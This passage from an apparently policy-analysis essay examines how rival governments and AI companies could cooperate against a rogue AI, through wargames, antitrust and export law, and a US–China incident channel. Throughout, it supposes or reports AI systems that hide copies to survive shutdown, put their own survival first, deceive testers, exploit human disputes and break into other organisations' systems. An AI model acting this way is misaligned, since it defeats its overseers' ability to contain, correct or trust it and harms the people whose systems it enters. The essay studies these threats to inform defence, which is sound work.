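In Intelligence Rising, an exercise that researchers first ran in 2018, participants represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. RAND's American players could assume that China would listen, but in this exercise the participants playing China can refuse. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play over four years.

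Rivals sometimes cooperated. The paper lists international agreements, and challenges to their robustness, among the recurring themes of play. Players also tended to form blocs by nationality, the most interesting result for joint defence. This suggests that Alder would find it easier to work with a competitor under the same government than with a foreign company, even if the foreign company had more of the rogue's copies in its data centres.

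These findings are the impressions of people who ran the games, not counts from recorded play. Facilitators also decide how the game world responds to the players, so their expectations can affect the results. Because the game is about a race, it encourages players to treat one another as the main danger.

Robot Insurgency still gives a more hopeful impression of cooperation between the United States and China than Intelligence Rising does, possibly for two reasons. RAND's players faced a rogue AI that threatened everyone, which may have made cooperation more attractive. They also never faced a Chinese team that could refuse, delay or cheat. Only a game with both a rogue AI and rival teams played by people could show which difference matters more.

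The tabletop exercise behind the *AI 2027* scenario takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to *AI 2027*. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Other participants played the US president, the president's chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A dice roll determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The other players could not assume that the AI was rogue, because the dice might have produced one that shared human values.

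### A shutdown that came too late

In one run in Washington, the rogue AI revealed itself early and the players did unite against it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay by one of the players, describes how they shut down the AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a copy of a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost.

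They had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue, which the essay gives as one reason for the defeat. A total shutdown is easier to negotiate than a partial one because nobody has to decide whose systems are trustworthy, but it gives up the incumbents' main advantage. If A and C kept some systems running to hunt for the rogue, each would have to accept the risk that the other's systems would be used for something else or were rogues themselves.

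The defeat is weak evidence about how a real contest would end, because the players decided the outcome by discussion. A group that thought a hidden AI could do less with a few computers might have declared victory. The delay is more informative, because the players agreed on what to do and still needed months to do it everywhere.

Another participant has compared two runs. In one, a competent US administration that was worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent, worried government, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, and could offer little to an American government and developer that did not fear a takeover. It could not persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

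If those results are realistic, much depends on who recognises the danger first. C could detect the rogue, understand it correctly and offer to cooperate, and still fail because A saw no need to. But one of the exercise's designers thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

In an April 2025 simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, participants also played China's government, along with US agencies and other foreign governments. The scenario, described in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. Participants struggled with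 how to verify intelligence and how strongly to respond, and one said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The institute's account does not describe how the players representing the US and China treated each other, so it provides little evidence about whether rivals would cooperate.

### Practising with competing companies

Companies can more easily take part as themselves. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a series of exercises on attacks involving AI systems. More than 50 specialists attended the first, a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the other participants, and CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies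 took part.

CISA wanted to learn what information companies and governments could usefully share during an incident, and what they needed from one another. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company, and had helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. This is a modest result, but it removes one of the simplest reasons Alder's engineers might fail to warn anyone.

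The second exercise tested a draft guide to cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Neither the goals CISA lists nor the reports of the first exercise mention whether companies would help a competitor when doing so would harm their own interests.

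### How much weight the exercises can bear

| Exercise | Main danger | Runs | Who played the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rogue AI agents | 4 | Nobody |
| RAND Europe's exercises | Criminals using an AI model | 3 | Nobody |
| Intelligence Rising | A race to build transformative AI | 43 | Human participants |
| AI 2027 exercise | Rapid AI progress, sometimes with misaligned AI | Many | Human participants |
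| Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | A possible loss of control | 1 | Human participants |
| CISA's exercises | Attacks involving AI systems | 2 | Competing companies attended as themselves |

Players in all of these exercises knew they were in a game. An official who proposes sharing secrets with Beijing during an exercise does not have to defend the decision to Congress, and a player who breaks an agreement does not start a real war. Players could therefore be more generous or more reckless than they would be in office.

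Exercise designers also choose the danger, which can settle in advance who or what is responsible. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn for certain in the second half that AI agents are responsible. Real officials might never be that certain, and their rivals might reach a different conclusion. RAND plans to let some future players attribute the attack quickly, which would help show whether better attribution changes what they do, but not whether China would believe the result.

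Four runs is also a very small sample. If only half of all such groups would call cooperation with China vital, four groups in a row would do so about 6 per cent of the time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND ran another scenario, about an AI-generated virus, ten times with 119 participants. But more runs with only American players would mainly improve the estimate of what Americans hope China would do.

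Players' prior beliefs can matter as much as the scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) studied a simulated race between the United States and China to develop artificial general intelligence. Players who thought the winner would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. A committee of people who share that belief might treat even a confirmed rogue AI as a chance to get ahead of China.

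Some findings recur despite these differences. RAND's American players, the European officials and the participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation all had trouble working out what they were facing. The American and European officials both depended on companies for information they could not check. Plans and contacts were missing in most of the exercises, and joint action took longer than the crisis allowed. RAND used the same method in its American and European exercises, so their results are not fully independent. But the Washington exercise, in which players needed months to unplug the servers, used a different design.

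Friendly governments also have trouble coordinating. FDD (2026) reports that allied teams in a 2026 NATO exercise on AI-enabled attacks by a human enemy coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. An observer said that ministries often worked in parallel instead of together, and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. Since allies who wanted to cooperate had trouble doing so, slow coordination between A and C would not prove that either was acting in bad faith.

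The exercises are much weaker evidence about whether rivals would keep their promises. RAND's American players called cooperation with China vital, but nobody played China. In Intelligence Rising, where somebody did, fragile agreements were a recurring problem. The Washington run suggests that an obvious rogue can unite people who are playing rivals, but one run cannot show how often that would happen.

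### AI systems as players

None of these exercises let AI systems act for rival governments or companies against a rogue AI. In the AI 2027 exercise, a human plays the AI. In the run with a worried China, that player represented AI systems with different instructions, which often conflicted, as one would expect under the inheritance view. The AI systems also used disputes between humans to advance their own goals. Because a person decided all of this, it shows only how a well-informed human expects AI systems to behave.

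Some other wargames have used real AI systems. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson argue that researchers do not yet know what causes AI players to escalate. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether hostility between A's and C's systems comes from their principals' wishes, their training or the organisers' description of the game.

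The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested whether an AI system could credibly imitate a government. The system played a hostile state against defence attachés from NATO countries in a fictional Arctic crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China after an AI-enabled weapon malfunctioned. The organisers chose at random whether China would escalate or try to preserve the status quo, so neither the humans nor the models could win its cooperation by negotiating.

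Imitating a government is also a different job from working for one. In a real emergency, C's system would read logs, write warnings and disconnect servers under orders from officials who could change their minds. To test that, organisers could put teams for A and C in separate rooms, each with its own AI system and private instructions, and choose the attacker at random so that neither team could assume it was facing a rogue AI. Alder and Birch could run a smaller version with their own systems, in which each would have to decide how much of its real incident data the other's AI could read.

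## Antitrust and other legal limits on joint defence

Unlike players in a simulated crisis, Alder and Birch would have to consult a lawyer before agreeing to pool their data or shut down servers. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors like them from agreeing on what each will sell, to whom and when, and some of what joint defence requires closely resembles such an agreement. Other laws limit what companies can send abroad, what they can repeat from a government briefing, and whose computers they can access.

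### How US law judges a deal between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means a company cannot defend them by showing that they did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms to competition.

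Preventing a disaster may not justify limiting competition under US antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. Companies that limited competition to stop a rogue AI would therefore need a justification other than public safety.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that delays a product on its own does not violate it, even if its rivals then do the same. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, and customers or competitors who lost money can all challenge an agreement, so reassurance from one federal official does not remove the risk. Private plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their losses.

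### Four things Alder and Birch might do

Sharing a warning carries the least risk. The address of a hostile server or the fingerprint of a malicious file reveals nothing about prices, so a court would apply the rule of reason and probably approve. There is also precedent for sharing information about suspicious customers. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell one another about building contracts, because some contractors were using them to obtain more cement than they were entitled to. Alder's list of odd accounts serves a similar purpose, though the risk would grow if the list also showed Birch how much each customer spent.

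Test results are slightly more sensitive, though Felstead thinks joint testing and exchanging incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Results for an unreleased model could reveal what a competitor was about to sell and when, which might make both companies compete less hard. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. These protections suit planned research much better than an emergency.

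If Alder and Birch agree to cut off the same customer, the customer may call it a boycott. In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Supreme Court said it had generally limited automatic illegality to boycotts that powerful firms use to stop customers or suppliers from dealing with a competitor. Disconnecting a rogue AI does not have that aim, so the rule of reason would probably apply. But some of the customers cut off would be innocent, and a start-up that lost both its cloud providers at once would have good reason to sue. The companies could lower the risk by exchanging evidence and then deciding separately, but they would then have no agreed time for the shutdown, and containment depends on having one.

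Jointly delaying a release carries the most legal risk of the four, because it restricts output. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme in which developers pause work when a model fails a safety test. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that the contract would be automatically illegal. If each developer instead hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails, the arrangement may still work like a joint restriction on output, although independent and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

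### Protection for sharing cyber threats

A decade ago, some cybersecurity companies also hesitated to share information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law did not, and should not, prevent companies from sharing cyber information for legitimate reasons. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the announcement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

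Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange indicators of cyber threats or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate them. The act also requires courts to promptly dismiss other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat.

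The act is in force but is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). It previously expired on 30 September 2025, was revived by Congress on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). On 8 December 2026, House members introduced another temporary spending bill that would extend it (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*, 2026).

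Hardly anybody in this dispute objects to sharing information about cyber threats. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal of the information-sharing law because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035, and they hope to get the extension into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

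### When the AI is the threat

Experts disagree about how well the 2015 act covers AI. Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that its definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", though he wants Congress to update them. Just Security says the act does not cover the current set of risks.

Whether the act applies depends largely on what the AI has done. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a computer system or the information on it, and it doesn't require the attacker to be human. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies could therefore have relied on the act to exchange threat indicators.

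The protection is much weaker before a break-in, when a warning would be most valuable. The act excludes Alder's odd accounts if they have only broken consumer terms of service. If a developer's new model deceives its testers, the act also doesn't clearly protect the developer when it tells a rival, because a model can deceive testers without attacking any computer.

The 2015 act also does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or plans for future competition, which directly affects detection. Alder and Birch could argue that the few suspicious accounts they need to compare are not a customer list, but a cautious lawyer might not let them test that argument in court.

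### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in the US Senate as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the House version, H.R. 9914. The sponsors have mostly promoted it as a defence against Chinese copying of American models, but its list of covered risks is much broader. An AI system falls within the list if it has the potential to:

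- suffer theft, copying or weaponisation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help somebody develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- substantially reduce the ability of its developer, its users or a government to monitor, contain or switch off the system;
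- improve itself, or help other AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries.

The fourth item is very close to a definition of a rogue AI. It explicitly includes deceptive and evasive activity, and it applies during development and testing as well as after release. A developer could therefore warn a rival about a model that had resisted control in the laboratory, even if the model had not yet attacked anyone.

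The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so Birch could lend Alder servers or engineers during recovery. Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin the restriction, they must describe the risk and the restriction's scope in writing to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but they do not have to wait for an answer. Companies can share a warning without giving this notice, although Schiff's office refers to notice before "any coordinated action" in its summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

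The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, so at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve other ends. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls on how its staff use it. For example, Alder could share Birch's logs with its security team but would need to keep them from its sales team.

The bill is ambiguous about cutting off a customer. Its protection for sharing excludes boycotts and exchanges of price information but, unlike the 2015 act, does not list customer lists among the exclusions. The boycott exclusion does not apply to the clause on delays and limits. If Alder and Birch agreed to disconnect accounts that a rogue AI controlled, they could argue that they were limiting the use of AI and had given notice. A court might accept that argument for the rogue's own accounts but reject it for an innocent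 customer whose software they had mistaken for the rogue.

| Joint act | Antitrust law without an exemption | Does the 2015 act help? | Would the 2026 bill help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a warning | Low risk under the rule of reason | Yes, for threats to computers | Yes, for any covered risk |
| Sharing test results | Fairly low risk, higher for unreleased models | Only if the results concern a cyber threat | Yes, for any covered risk |
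| Cutting off a common customer | Possibly an illegal boycott | No, if it is a boycott | Perhaps, after notice |
| Jointly delaying a release | Possibly illegal per se | No | Yes, after notice |

The bill remains a proposal, and its supporters have also tried to use other legislation. In June, Latta drafted an earlier version as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which the House Rules Committee published. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

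### A safe harbour that companies have to prove

The bill gives companies an affirmative defence against antitrust claims. It states that the protected conduct does not violate antitrust law, but a company that relies on this must prove, as more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and only for security. Schiff's summary calls the bill a "targeted affirmative defense", while his press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), uses "statutory exemption". Banks calls it an "antitrust safe harbor" in his office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). This is accurate in the loose sense that companies escape liability if they meet the conditions, but they can still be sued.

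An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that warning Birch is worth $1 million to Alder. Alder's lawyers expect a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $10 million to fight, and a 2 per cent chance of losing it. Losing would cost $600 million, three times damages of $200 million. In millions of dollars, the expected legal cost is

0.05 × (10 + 0.02 × 600) = 1.1,

so Alder stays silent, although it would win 98 times out of 100. If a new defence cut the chance of losing to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $0.53 million and Alder would send the warning. But nearly all of that remaining cost is the price of going to court. If a judge had to dismiss the case early, at a cost to Alder of $1 million, the expected cost would be only $0.08 million.

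The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop the companies if they fail to prove their defence, or if their cooperation, however well meant, is likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint delay by American developers might let a less careful developer take the lead. Latta's June version gave officials more power than the July bill, which requires them to persuade a judge. Under the June version, the companies would have lost their protection if either the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith.

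### Whether the law is what keeps developers apart

In their Just Security article, Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane describe antitrust fears as a central factor. They note that each case depends heavily on its facts, so a researcher may need a long legal review before calling a counterpart at another company. Getting advance advice through official channels often takes months. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have not yet replaced them. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify Chinese copying of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it.

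Schnabel and Crane helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they have an interest in the diagnosis, but they admit that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Felstead, who also favours reform, accepts that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation. He thinks uncertainty is enough to deter companies, because investigations are expensive even for those that have done nothing wrong.

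The lapses of the 2015 act offer a rough test of whether companies need legal protection to share information. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining. Members of his Alliance already had contracts, contacts and years of practice. AI developers have much less of this and may be more like the newcomers. Participation in the government's own exchange fell by two-thirds while the act was fully in force, so legal protection is not enough to make companies share.

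A change in the law would at least show which developers were willing to coordinate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate safely, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Jim Banks). If Alder still told Birch nothing after the change, it would probably be because Alder did not want to.

### Fear of a cartel

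An agreement to delay new models could also be very profitable. Each developer could keep selling its existing model without worrying that a rival was about to release a better one, and could spend less on computing power. Customers would face higher prices and worse products. Safety is a convenient justification because outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Even under the 2026 bill, customers might never learn of the agreement, because the government would have to keep the companies' notice confidential.

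In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had replied that safety work could go ahead without one.

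Altman is right about warnings and most test results, which are probably lawful already. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement to slow down, which is close to the restrictions that courts condemn automatically. The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Executives who separately say in public that slower progress would be wise have not necessarily made one, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat mere parallel behaviour as a conspiracy. But the lawsuit could deter people even if it fails. A lawyer at Alder, for example, might advise its executives to say nothing about Birch's safety problems, even in an emergency.

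In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Regulators can issue guidance faster than legislators can pass a statute, and can correct it if companies abuse it. Guidance may be enough for sharing warnings, because that is probably legal and the main obstacle is doubt about whether it is. It would help less with a joint delay, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

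### Competition law in Europe

An American exemption would not protect Alder and Birch in the European Union, where both presumably sell their products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it can apply to companies based elsewhere if their agreement affects the European market. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

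European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies carry the burden of proof, as they do under the American bill. A short exchange of technical warnings might not restrict competition at all, and could meet these conditions if it did. An open-ended pause would be less likely to meet the last two. A separate exemption covers joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, which the leading developers might exceed.

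European privacy law also limits the sharing of customer records. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary. So Alder could more easily send Birch the payment pattern it had noticed than the names of everyone who fitted it.

### Exports and secrets

Export controls can stop a willing company from helping. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries, and giving it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department also lists organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used to investigate the July intrusion. Hugging Face was free to download that model, but an American developer might need a licence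 to send Z.ai a powerful tool for finding a rogue AI.

The rules allow some simpler kinds of help. Information that a company publishes for everyone is generally exempt, and the controls on hacking software make an exception for responding to cyber incidents. A public warning would therefore be easier to send to China than a private copy of a defensive model. The government can also change the rules quickly. The controls it placed on two Anthropic models this summer lasted 18 days, according to Just Security, but that is a long time to be without a defensive tool in an emergency.

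China also restricts what companies can share. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their network products to the government within two days. They may not share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese cloud company discovered how the rogue AI was breaking into its servers, it could tell the American company that wrote the vulnerable software, but it could not warn other American companies that used the software until the flaw was made public.

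Classified information is hard to share even within a single country. Suppose A's intelligence agency learns from a spy in C that the rogue has reached Alder's servers. The agency can brief only Alder staff with security clearances, who cannot pass the details to Birch or to most of Alder's engineers. The 2015 act requires US agencies to have procedures for sharing classified indicators with cleared companies and for declassifying them where possible. These procedures work best when officials can separate the useful fact, such as a server's address, from how they learned it.

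### Entering other people's computers

Containing a rogue AI may require deleting its copies from machines whose owners do not know the copies are there. Alder can suspend accounts and remove software in its own data centres, subject to its contracts, but it cannot do the same in Birch's. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for a victim pursuing an attacker. The 2015 act lets a company defend another's systems with written consent, but it does not cover measures that damage or break into the systems of anyone who has not agreed. Alder and Birch could sign such consents before an emergency and specify exactly which systems each could act on.

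Governments can do more within their own territory. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. The agents deleted only that code and did not repair the flaw that had let it in. This would be a useful model for acting against a rogue AI, but an AI that spread within hours could do so before the court gave permission.

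Borders make the problem harder. French police partly got around them in 2019 by taking over a server in France that controlled a worm called Retadup. When infected machines contacted the server for instructions, it sent back a command that made the worm delete itself. This removed the worm from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The method depended on the worm taking commands from a central server, and a capable rogue AI would probably avoid relying on one.

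Without such a weakness, the defenders need permission. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. It does not give them a general right to delete programs there, and neither China nor Russia has joined it. If the rogue's last copies were in C's data centres, A's officials could send C a list of the copies and the tool to remove them. Deleting them without C's consent could violate C's sovereignty, and C might reasonably mistake the operation for an attack.

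## Standing arrangements for warning and joint response

A's officials could get C's permission to remove a rogue AI's copies much faster if governments and companies had agreed before the emergency on who calls whom, what justifies a call and what each side does after receiving one.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, mostly before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it while the incident is still under way.

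The Forum's six members already share information under a voluntary 2025 agreement, which limits what they may do with a rival's information. They may use it to improve their monitoring and to find flaws in their own systems, so Birch could search for the accounts that Alder had described. They may also use it to prepare plans and countermeasures for incidents. The brief mentions no duty to help another member during an emergency.

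The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Several American states have their own reporting laws. But a report to an authority does not by itself warn other companies that a rogue AI may have reached. Delay also matters, because a rogue AI that doubled its copies every day would have 32 times as many after five days.

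Joint response barely exists. The affected developer normally leads the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring incident reports does not create the capacity to act on them.

The Forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, because broad ones could bury serious reports under trivial ones. It would leave the sharing of near misses and early warning signs voluntary. It also advises that taking part in sharing should not trigger a duty to report, since companies would then share less. These are reasonable points, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. OpenAI's warning signs in May and June 2026 might well have counted as near misses. Under the Forum's approach, any warning to outsiders would then have depended on the judgment of staff who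 did not yet understand what they were seeing.

The Forum also advises against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. This recommendation suits a fast-moving rogue AI better, because a first notice could state only what has happened and where, and the explanation could follow.

### The US–China channel

The most important new arrangement between rival governments is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026. Its purpose has changed since the two governments first agreed to talk. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026), while China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that by September, Bessent was proposing that the governments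 notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the plan included an emergency hotline, and that the dialogue aimed to find common ground on major risks such as out-of-control agents.

The two governments announced the result in nearly matching words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI" in both places. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

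*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's statement does not use the term. This is probably only a disagreement about wording, but it could matter if someone later argued that an escaped model was not advanced enough to count as "super intelligence".

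Bessent gave a fuller account in November. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he describes a line through which each government could quickly alert the other when one of its own models causes a serious incident. This would suit an accident in which the developer knows it has lost control, but it would work poorly while the model's origin is unknown. When Hugging Face discovered its intruder in July, nobody there knew whose model was responsible, so no government could have reported the incident as its own.

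### Staffing, thresholds and what follows an alert

Neither government has said who will answer the hotline. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. A commentator in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) writes that no Chinese body has clearly taken responsibility for the hotline. Trade officials can agree to create a hotline, but someone who understands server logs has to be on duty at all hours.

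The connection with trade gives officials regular reasons to meet, but it also means that trade disputes can disrupt the channel. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such contacts can lapse easily. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led on the American side by the National Security Council and the State Department, but this channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

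The threshold for using the new channel is just as unclear. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington might have considered the incident a minor technical fault while Beijing considered it an intrusion by an American company. Huxiu's commentator also asks who decides that a threat is serious and whether one government can set the threshold alone.

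The commentator also retells a CNN report that, in the spring, an AI system used by American military analysts wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst recognised the error. The mistake could have started a fight, though no AI had escaped anyone's control. CNN's report appeared eight days before the agreement, and the commentator suggests on that basis that the near miss led to the channel, but neither government has connected the two.

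Some Chinese participants seem to want firm rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, suggests that the governments define serious loss of control and agree on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and on what happens to a government that doesn't report them. It mentions models that escape. A channel with these rules would come much closer to covering a rogue AI than the September announcement does.

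Nothing public explains what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes. The two governments plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an unknown AI took over military drones, officials would first have to decide which of the two lines to use.

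### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

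Bessent did not mention it either when he described the results the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human was involved. The agreement might prevent A's military AI from striking C on its own after misreading an attack by a rogue, but it does not help the two countries find or remove the rogue.

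On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the separate AI dialogue as scheduled for that month. Public accounts do not show whether officials held it and record no decision about staffing, thresholds or response. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A hotline and a promise to disarm accidents

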